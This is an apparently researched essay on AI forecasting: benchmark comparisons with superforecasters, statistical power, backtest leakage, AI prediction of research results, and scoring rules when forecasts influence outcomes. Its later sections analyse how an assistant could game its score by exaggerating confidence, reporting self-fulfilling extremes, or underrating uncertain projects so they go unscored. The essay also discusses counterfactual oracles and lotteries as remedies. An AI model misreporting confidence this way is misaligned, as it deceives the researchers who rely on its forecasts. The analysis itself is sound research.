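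A p-value of 0.14 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 14% of the time. That is too often to conclude that their accuracy differs, but a real difference could still exist, since a test with few questions will often miss one.

The institute acknowledged the main weaknesses of its claim. The human forecasts date from 2024, and extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, and the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

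### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied within days. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections concern the design of the test, and readers can check them. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute compares constantly improving machines with a single snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, and Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also considers many of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, too easy to answer from databases.

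The humans' skill may not have changed much in two years, so the old baseline isn't necessarily unfair to them. The bigger problem is that nobody can check the adjustment linking their 2024 questions to the AI systems' 2026 questions until superforecasters answer new ones. AI also may not have matched the best that people can do in teams, which ForecastBench didn't measure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. As one reader objected, this gives the humans an advantage, because the median is typically more accurate than any one member of the crowd. The objection applies less to entries like Cassi's, which combine several models.

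### Do the best systems improve on the market price?

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market prices they see. The institute had itself reported that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Models forecast much better when they can see the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus found that they typically scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with it and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9, so the models' changes to it tended to make the forecasts worse.

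The version of Cassi's system that Bastani and colleagues described makes its own forecast first, then compares it with the market price. If the two differ significantly, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

Dominus compared all 527 entries that had at least 50 settled market questions as of 11 August 2026 with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. With that many entries, a few will look good by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests, and after the correction none did significantly better.

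Dominus presents the figure of 442 as a comparison with the price that entrants saw, but the scores behind it use the price on the day of the deadline, which is ten days newer and more accurate. The newer price has a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older one. An entrant that copied the price in its prompt would therefore look worse than the market, and some of the 442 may have done little more than that. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored the same as the older price or worse.

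Two forecasters come close to beating the market. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173 (p = 0.017) and Cassi's was −0.0220 (p = 0.004), with each p-value calculated as if that forecaster were the only one tested. Dominus defends testing them separately because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had done so well on many of the same questions.

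The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the system matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates only eight times a year, so the sample is small.

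Market prices are good evidence, so a user who only wants an accurate number shouldn't mind if it comes from a market. But few claims about alignment methods have a market price. For the rest, the relevant measure is how well a system forecasts without one, and nobody has published that figure for the leading systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been open about most of this. As Dominus acknowledges, it had already disclosed the advantage of seeing the price, and it publishes a separate leaderboard without the entries that see it. It told Dominus that the price on the day of the deadline is the right comparison for the main leaderboard because those entrants have their own tools. Dominus mainly objects to how other people repeat the parity claim.

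Dominus also found that the published scores can change even when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had been fixed since 2024. The question pool had come to include harder questions, which raised the constant that ForecastBench adds back to every score. Readers can therefore compare entrants' scores from the same day, but not scores from April and August.

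### Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals

Metaculus avoids two of these problems in its own contests by recruiting human forecasters for each one and hiding their forecasts from the AI systems, or bots. In the spring 2026 season, ten "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions as the bots. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organisers chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the 99 couldn't help a bot qualify. They then combined each team's forecasts into one.

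On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 70%, the bots score −15 if it happens and +29 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
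| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, which is the basis for the last interval in the table. The improvement since mid-2025 is large, but the change between spring and summer 2026 could easily be luck. Four of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment's July post said Metaculus's Pros led "by a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but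 not in either 2026 season.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament that both people and bots enter. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and warns against concluding from them that AI equals human forecasters.

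Some developers point to their trading profits instead. The Hindustan Times article reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. A trader can profit reliably only by knowing something that the price doesn't reflect. But returns also depend on how much a trader risks on each bet, and the traders people hear about are the most successful of many, so a profit is harder to interpret than a score on a fixed list of questions.

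### How many settled questions are enough?

Neither contest has enough questions to rule out a modest gap between people and AI. To see why, suppose that each claim in a set has a 70% chance of proving true. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. When a claim proves true, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07. When it proves false, her score is worse by 0.13. Her average advantage is

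0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The standard deviation of the difference on a single question is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.0917, which is nine times as large. Suppose the scorer wants an 80% chance of detecting the better forecaster, using a one-sided test that would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 0.842 and 1.645, so she needs

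((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 520 questions.

If the second forecaster says 65% instead of 60%, the gap between the two forecasts is half as wide and the number of questions needed rises to about 2,080. Showing only that claims given 60% come true more often than that takes about 140 questions, because the scorer has to distinguish a frequency of 70% from one of 60%. Comparing the Brier scores for forecasts of 60% and 70% takes more questions because those scores are equal at a frequency of 65%, so the scorer has to distinguish 70% from 65%.

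The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of 20 and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the scorer needs 2.9 times as many questions, or about 1,500. Claims about alignment methods are often true or false together, so their correlation could easily be higher.

The superforecasters have 57 settled market questions on ForecastBench, and the spring Metaculus contest had 99 questions. On Metaculus's scale, the forecaster who says 60% would average about 2.2 points worse than the one who says 70%. The interval for the spring contest ranges from the bots being nearly 5 points behind the Pros to more than 2 points ahead.

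### Past events and questions written by AI

Backtesting can quickly provide thousands of settled questions by testing a model on events that have already happened. The scorer asks about events that took place after the model's training data ends and lets the model search only pages published before each event. Information about the outcome can still leak in several ways. For example, a page with an old date may include later edits, or the model may have been trained on more recent text than its developer realises.

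Paleka and colleagues describe how the choice of questions can leak answers in a backtest, which can include only questions that have already settled. Suppose a scorer in 2026 uses the question "Will a laboratory announce this result before 2030?" The question can't settle as "no" until 2030, so it can be in the set only if the laboratory has already announced the result. A forecaster who works this out can say 100% without knowing anything about the laboratory.

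Hindsight also affects which questions people ask. Before March 2023, few people would have thought to ask whether Silicon Valley Bank was about to collapse. Someone who writes that question afterwards for a backtest gives the forecaster a hint that this bank is worth worrying about.

Several papers have claimed, based on backtests, that AI beats superforecasters. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus says it doesn't consider these results conclusive, partly because many of the papers acknowledge problems with leaked information.

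Even a careful backtest can favour models with newer training data. FutureSearch tested models on stored copies of the web and looked for signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had known the outcomes in advance. In a sample of the model's searches, FutureSearch found no terms that only later events would have made relevant. But the compared models' training data ended at different dates between June 2025 and May 2026, so FutureSearch couldn't rule out that newer data had helped Opus 5 search more effectively.

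The other way to get more questions is to have AI write and settle them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Nikos Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and settle them several months later. They estimated that about 96% of the questions were unambiguous and possible to check, and that the agents settled about 95% correctly. Metaculus's own process also fails sometimes, and it annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. Good Judgment had more trouble with AI-written questions on complex topics, and some of those questions assumed data that didn't exist.

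Settling 5% of questions incorrectly matters when the differences between forecasters are small. Random errors reward forecasters for moving their probabilities towards 50%, and errors that aren't random are worse. If the AI that settles the questions relies on the same unreliable websites as the AI that forecasts them, the forecaster gets credit for making the same mistakes.

### Forecasts years ahead

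ForecastBench has questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of those that have settled had short horizons. If an assistant gives a 70% chance that a training method will still work on much stronger models, that forecast may take years to settle, and there is little evidence about how accurate anyone is that far ahead.

The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers slightly longer periods, using 38 questions that superforecasters and subject experts answered in 2022 and that settled by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate.

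*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Philip Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest test. In 1988 and 1997, experts estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire the weapons, but specialists had no such advantage on borders. Accuracy also declined faster over time on subjects where expertise hadn't improved the shorter-range forecasts.

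Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. But few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any given 25 years, so even a forecaster with no skill could get a good Brier score. The comparison between specialists and generalists is therefore more informative than the scores themselves. Neither result is much evidence about forecasting a fast-moving subject such as AI, and all the forecasters were human.

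Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that the ideal test would be to remove all knowledge of recent events from a model and then ask it to forecast them. This backtest would take an afternoon instead of decades, but any trace of later knowledge would spoil it.

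Short questions also give little practice with conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a method works if a laboratory trains a model ten times larger. In the institute's test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expect gradual improvement.

Forecasts about AI itself have been especially weak. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts reply that these failures are connected and should count as one large mistake, after which forecasts may return to normal. If so, years of questions about AI amount to far fewer independent tests than there are questions, and the record can't yet show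 whether forecasters have a lasting bias.

### What a good record shows about honesty

An assistant aiming for the best expected score should report its actual confidence on questions it expects to be scored. However, reporting 60% when it believes 70% worsens its expected score by only 0.01 per question, so a scorer would need about 520 settled questions to detect the difference. Even then, the scorer couldn't tell from the score whether the assistant had misreported its confidence or misjudged the claims.

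A leaderboard weakens the incentive to report honest probabilities, because it rewards rank. Suppose ten entrants are tied with one question left, and all believe the event is 70% likely. If nine report 70% and the tenth reports 100%, the tenth wins outright with probability 0.7 and otherwise comes last. An entrant who cares only about first place should therefore exaggerate. Exaggerating is less attractive with hundreds of questions left, but an entrant who is behind near the end still has a reason to do it.

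The record also does not show whether an assistant that submits the market price believes it. An assistant that trusts the price would get the same score as one that disagrees with it but submits it because it is safer.

A long, accurate record is good evidence that an assistant's next forecast of the same kind deserves trust, as long as the assistant again expects someone to check the answer. The record is much weaker evidence for trusting the assistant when it gives 70% to a claim that nobody will ever settle, because it would face no penalty for misstating its confidence.

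## What if a forecast about research changes which research succeeds?

The people who read a forecast about research often decide whether that research happens. A laboratory that can afford ten experiments will tend to run the ten that its AI assistant rates most highly. Those experiments get money, computing time and effort, which make them more likely to succeed, while the rejected ones never produce a result. A forecast can therefore change the outcome it would be scored against, or stop anyone from learning that outcome. Either problem is serious only if people have reason to act on the forecasts, which depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

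### How well models predict research results

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test with 200 pairs of abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each pair contains an original abstract and a version that neuroscientists rewrote to change the study's result. The task is to pick the original. A language model's choice was the version whose words it assigned a higher probability.

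Fifteen models averaged 81.4% correct, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The neuroscientists reached only 66.2% on the topics they claimed to know best. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods, not just spotting altered wording. However, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, so a high score doesn't require reading a study as a scientist would.

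Off-the-shelf models have been worse at predicting results in AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting round a model's safety training, and asked models which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got about half right, which is chance. After training on 6,000 older pairs, with a tool for finding related papers, it got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right.

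Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 human experts, five for each topic. The trained system got 64.4% right (29 pairs) and the experts' majority vote got 48.9% (22 pairs). With so few pairs, the difference could be luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar 77.1% for a much smaller model trained on leaderboard results. GPT-5 got 61.1% without that training.

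Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict a machine-learning program's score after each of 288 proposed changes. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes in score, meaning that the two shared about half of their variation. Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranked first would deliver about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

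When Opus 5.5 predicts a change of a given size, the actual change is about 80% as large on average, so a user should shrink its predictions slightly. The 80% is the slope of a line fitted to actual changes as a function of predicted ones. A line fitted the other way, to predicted changes as a function of actual ones, has a slope of 0.61. The two slopes multiply to R², which is 0.49, so the first is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the 0.61 slope that all the models underestimate large changes, but that slope would be below 1 even for an ideal forecaster, since part of every result is unforeseeable.

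In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models researchers' registered trial plans and compared the models' forecasts with results published after their training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' 80% intervals contained roughly 80% of the results. Vivalt compared the models only with simple benchmarks, so the study doesn't show whether economists would have done better.

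Earlier social-science studies did compare AI forecasts with human ones. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 experts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a larger test from 2024 in which GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the results and matched or beat those of human forecasters. GPT-4 did much worse on field experiments, which take place in everyday settings. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but these came from well-known economics papers that the model may have seen in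 training.

The least encouraging results come from the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. More than half of the questions required a number or a written answer. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose with how predictable they thought an outcome was, from about 5% when they thought it impossible to predict without the experiment to about 80% when they thought it very predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever confidence they stated. The newest systems tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so later ones may do better.

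The forecasts are good enough to be useful for choosing experiments, at least in machine learning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on groups of training runs that were 20% complete. For the initial training of models, continuing only the run that it forecast would end best gave a final result close to the best in the group, and used 34% to 43% less computing than a method that kept the current leaders going. For later stages of training, the forecasts were no better than keeping the leaders.

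Some of the error will remain however good the models become. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement about experiments, notes that two correct implementations of the same experiment can produce different scores. This was a minor problem in Bansal and colleagues' data, where 58 of 66 ideas gave nearly the same result when two different models implemented them.

### When the forecast changes the result

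In all these tests, researchers obtained the results without acting on the predictions. The theory of scoring rules normally assumes this too. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

Suppose instead that a laboratory gives a project more computing time the higher the assistant's reported chance of success, r, and that the project's true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6r. With no support it has a 20% chance, and with full support 80%. Writing p for the true chance, the expected Brier score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², and putting in p = 0.2 + 0.6r gives

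0.2 + 0.2r(1 − r)

The assistant's report r equals the probability that results from it only if r = 0.2 + 0.6r, which means r = 0.5. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a fixed point, because it still reflects the forecaster's beliefs after she has made it. But r(1 − r) is largest at 0.5, so the only honest report gets the worst expected score.

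| Reported chance | True chance, self-fulfilling case (0.2 + 0.6r) | Expected Brier score | True chance, self-defeating case (0.8 − 0.6r) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 | 65% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 | 35% | 0.39 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 20% | 0.80 |

An assistant that reports 100% claims a certainty it doesn't have, since one in five such projects will fail, yet it scores better than an honest assistant. Reporting 0% scores equally well. One report leads to an 80% chance of success and the other makes the project likely to fail, but both get the same Brier score, so something other than accuracy will decide which the assistant chooses.

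The logarithmic score also rewards false reports here, but its best reports are less extreme, at about 84% and 16%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses a more general model and finds that strictly proper rules also fail to deter experts from manipulating the world with their forecasts.

The size of this distortion depends on how strongly the forecast affects the result. If moving the report from 0% to 100% changes the true chance by more than 50 percentage points, a report of either 0% or 100% gets the best expected Brier score. When the effect is smaller, the distortion is milder. For example, if the true chance is 0.6 + 0.2r, where r is the reported probability, the honest report is 75% and the best-scoring one is about 83%.

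Laboratories often make yes-or-no decisions, and these can allow more than one honest report. Suppose a laboratory funds any project the assistant rates at 50% or more, and that funded projects have an 80% chance of success and unfunded ones have none. Reports of 80% and 0% are then both honest, because each matches the chance of success that results from it. The expected Brier score is 0.16 for the first and a perfect 0 for the second. If the scorer counts unfunded projects as failures, an assistant can therefore get a perfect score by forecasting 0% for every project.

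Warnings usually have the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant reports the chance r that a model will fail a safety test, and its developers work harder to fix the model when r is higher, so that the true chance of failure is 0.8 − 0.6r. The expected Brier score is then 2.2r² − 2.2r + 0.8, which is lowest at r = 0.5. This is also the only honest report, since the true chance of failure is then 50%. The two coincide because the numbers are symmetrical. If the true chance were 0.6 − 0.6r, the honest report would be 37.5% and the best-scoring one about 41%.

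An assistant that always says 50% also scores 0.25, so a useful warning scores no better than an uninformative one. A stronger warning scores worse. If the assistant says 80%, the developers' work lowers the true chance of failure to 32%, and the assistant's expected score is 0.45, even though the warning helped the developers.

### Does endorsement create success?

The worked case assumes that support raises a project's chance of success by up to 60 percentage points. No experiment has measured this effect for AI advice, but there is evidence about grants and popularity.

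In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt studied a Dutch grant programme for recent PhD graduates. They compared applicants whose review scores fell just above the funding threshold with those just below it, so reviewers had rated the two groups about equally. Over the next eight years, the winners accumulated more than twice as much funding as the non-winners. They were also 50% more likely to be professors at the start of 2018 (Bol, *Inequality in science funding*, 2018).

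*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes the gap partly to winners having more resources to apply for further grants and partly to losers giving up. The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 20% of applicants just above the funding line later won another grant, compared with 18% of those just below it. That difference could be due to chance. Winning didn't improve the reviews of later applications, but it made researchers more likely to apply again.

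The Dutch study supports only part of the argument about AI advice. It shows what happens after people receive money, and an assistant's forecast brings money only if a funder acts on it. The study also measures careers, and a larger grant doesn't necessarily mean better research. In British medical research, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that early-career awards led to more research income but no other difference in academic output across the whole sample, although women who won awards gained more citations than women who didn't. If an assistant predicts that a project will attract funding, its endorsement could easily make that true. If it predicts that a training method will keep a stronger model honest, more money can help researchers improve the method, but it can't make a hopeless one work.

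Popularity experiments test the first step, whether an endorsement changes people's choices. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) created an online music market in which 12,207 participants could listen to unknown songs and download them. Partway through, they inverted the popularity figures that some participants saw, so that the least popular song appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. They also found that the distortion weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity and reduced total downloads.

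The recovery of the best songs fits an earlier experiment with 14,341 participants, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal and harder to predict, but the best songs rarely did poorly. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers an explanation. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, their choices give others a reason to do the same.

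False criticism may be easier to correct than false praise. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on more than 100,000 website comments, in which randomly chosen comments received an artificial first vote, up or down. An artificial up-vote led to more up-votes. An artificial down-vote led to more down-votes but also to more up-votes countering it, and those comments ended up no worse off.

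Research has less protection of this kind. A listener can try an unpopular song in a few minutes, and a reader can see that a down-voted comment is sensible, but to find out whether a low-rated experiment would have worked, someone has to pay for it. The music experiments therefore probably understate how long a mistaken forecast of failure would last. They may overstate how often a mistaken forecast of success comes true, because downloads are what popularity means for a song, whereas a research method has to pass a test that doesn't depend on what people think of it. (When experts' later judgement replaces the test, an AI's forecast may sway that too.)

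### Projects that never get a result

Even if a forecast has no effect on whether a method works, it can determine whether anyone finds out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains it with the usual example, bail. An algorithm may predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, but the outcome can be observed only for defendants whom a judge released.

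*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. They showed that when outcomes depend on existing human decisions, it can be very hard to learn about alternative decisions. Medical researchers had been studying a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong.

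To see what this does to an assistant's record, suppose it rates 50 projects at 80% and 50 at 20%, and the laboratory runs only the first group. If 40 of those succeed, the record is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. Now consider two possibilities for the other 50:

- If 10 of them would have succeeded, the assistant sorted the projects well. Its Brier score over all 100 would be 0.16, and its skill compared with the base rate would be 0.36.
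- If 30 of them would have succeeded, the laboratory has thrown away most of a good set of projects. The assistant's Brier score over all 100 would be 0.28, worse than always saying 50%.

The laboratory sees the same record in both cases. It can't even credit a good assistant for sorting the projects, because all the projects it ran had the same forecast, and the assistant's skill on those alone is zero.

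Selective scoring also gives the assistant a reason to misreport. Suppose it is 60% confident that a project will succeed, and the laboratory runs projects rated at 50% or above. If it reports 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it reports 40%, the laboratory drops the project and the forecast is never scored. An assistant with an average score of 0.16 can therefore protect that average by giving low forecasts for every project it is unsure about, so that the laboratory drops them.

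The same gap affects the data behind AI predictions of research results. Wen and colleagues took their ideas from conference papers and Mule and colleagues took theirs from leaderboards, but researchers seldom publish ideas they abandoned early. A model trained on pairs of published ideas learns to predict which did better, but its training data include few of the projects that a laboratory would most want it to rule out. Wen and colleagues' small test on unpublished projects is closer to that use, and accuracy there was 63.6%, compared with 77% in their main result.

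### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

One solution is to score forecasts that users haven't seen, so the forecasts can't have influenced the research. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed the "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering AI system that chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism. Occasionally, a separate part of the system triggers an "erasure event", in which users don't see the answer. The designers reward the system for its accuracy on those occasions, without telling it in advance which they will be.

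In the worked case, suppose that the project would have a 40% chance of success if the laboratory never saw a forecast. The assistant's answer counts towards its score only if nobody has read it, so no scored report can change the project's chance. The usual argument for proper scoring rules then applies, and the best report is 40%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this works in general. The actual state of the world no longer affects the system's reward, so the system has no incentive to influence it.

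Scoring only unseen warnings is also fair to the assistant, because it isn't penalized for warnings that led developers to fix the problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that when people ask an AI system to identify risks, they want its predictions to be self-negating, meaning that the predictions help prevent the harm they describe.

The first drawback is that the forecast can differ from the project's chance of success once the laboratory acts on it. If the laboratory reads "40%" and allocates its computing time accordingly, the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 44%. The difference is small here, but could be large if the forecast leads the laboratory to support the project much more or much less than it normally would.

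The second drawback is that hiding forecasts requires many more of them. If 5% are hidden, a scorer who needs 520 settled questions to tell a forecaster who gives 70% from one who gives 60% has to collect about 10,400 forecasts. The laboratory also has to decide without advice whenever a forecast is hidden. Hiding forecasts doesn't solve the selective labels problem either, because the laboratory still drops some projects on its own judgement and never learns how they would have gone.

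Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits how much information an answer can contain, to prevent the system from manipulating its users into releasing it. That wouldn't solve the problem here, because a single probability contains very little information and is still enough to move the project's chance of success from 20% to 80% in the worked case.

### Running some low-rated projects at random

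A laboratory can learn about rejected projects by running a few of them. Statistical corrections for missing outcomes commonly assume that every case has some chance of entering the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says this is rarely reasonable when people's choices determine which outcomes are observed, because people never choose some kinds of case. A laboratory can make the assumption true by choosing some low-rated projects by lottery.

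Of the 100 projects in the example, the laboratory could run all 50 of the high-rated ones and five of the others, chosen at random. Each of the five represents ten projects, so the scorer multiplies its Brier score by ten before averaging. On average, this gives the same result as running all 100. It also removes the incentive to talk the laboratory out of uncertain projects, because a low rating makes a project less likely to be run but makes its score count for proportionately more if it is.

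Five projects are weak evidence, though. If the assistant's 20% forecast is right, three or more of the five will succeed about 6% of the time, which would wrongly suggest that it is too pessimistic. If the true rate is 60%, two or fewer will succeed about 32% of the time, and the laboratory may fail to notice the mistake. If the assistant is right, the laboratory also gives up about three successes by running the lottery, because it could have spent the money on five more projects with an 80% chance. Smaller, cheaper versions of the low-rated projects would reduce this loss, as long as their results predict those of the full versions.

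A lottery alone doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because a team that knows its project had a low rating may put less effort into it. The laboratory would also have to hide the ratings from the teams and give each project the same resources.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

Another approach is to forecast the outcome under each decision. In the worked case, the assistant would report a 20% chance of success with no support and an 80% chance with full support. Neither figure depends on what the assistant says, so reporting them can't make them come true. The laboratory also learns how much its support would raise the chance of success, which a single figure of 50% doesn't show.

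A decision market applies this idea to betting. Traders bet on the outcome of each available option, the decision-maker uses the prices to pick one, and the result settles only the bets on that option. The weakness is again that only the chosen option is scored. Suppose a laboratory will run whichever of two projects has the higher forecast, and the assistant believes the first has a 60% chance of success and the second 10%. If it reports both honestly, the laboratory runs the first, and the assistant expects a Brier score of 0.24. If it instead reports 5% for the first, the laboratory runs the second, and the assistant expects a better score of 0.09. The false 5% forecast is never scored because the laboratory doesn't run the first project.

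The remedy is again a lottery, in which the decision-maker gives every option some chance of selection, whatever the forecasts, and divides the score by the chosen option's chance. This makes the scoring rule proper, but the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option she believes is worse, and forecasters must believe that she will. Options with a low chance of selection also produce very large scores when chosen, so luck has a big effect on any one forecaster's record.

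The assistant also has to make more forecasts. Three levels of support for each of 100 projects require 300 forecasts, but only 100 can ever be scored because each project receives only one level. The extra forecasts may also be less reliable, since AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### Scoring rules that allow for influence

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to the honest one as the scorer likes, even though the forecast affects the outcome. Their proof requires a limit on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome.

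The following rule, in which higher scores are better, shows how this is possible. For a large number k, the assistant scores

e^(kr) × (1 + k(1 − r)) if the project succeeds, and e^(kr) × (1 − kr) if it fails.

If the forecast has no influence, the best report is the true chance, so the rule is strictly proper. In the worked case, the best report is 0.5 + 1.5/k, which is 55% when k = 30 and 51.5% when k = 100. Reporting 55% gives the project a true chance of 53%. The rule works because a higher report increases the penalty for overstatement much faster than it increases the project's chance.

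However, the rule barely distinguishes between low probabilities. With k = 30, an error of a few points affects the score about 26 billion times as much near 90% as near 10%. An assistant gets almost no credit for careful forecasts about unpromising projects, and one lucky or unlucky result on a high forecast can outweigh all its other forecasts. The limit on influence also has to hold in practice, and a laboratory may not know how strongly it reacts to its assistant's forecasts.

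Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can do the same for questions with more than two possible outcomes. A scorer therefore can't rely on this fix for a single question that asks whether a method will fail, work partly or work fully.

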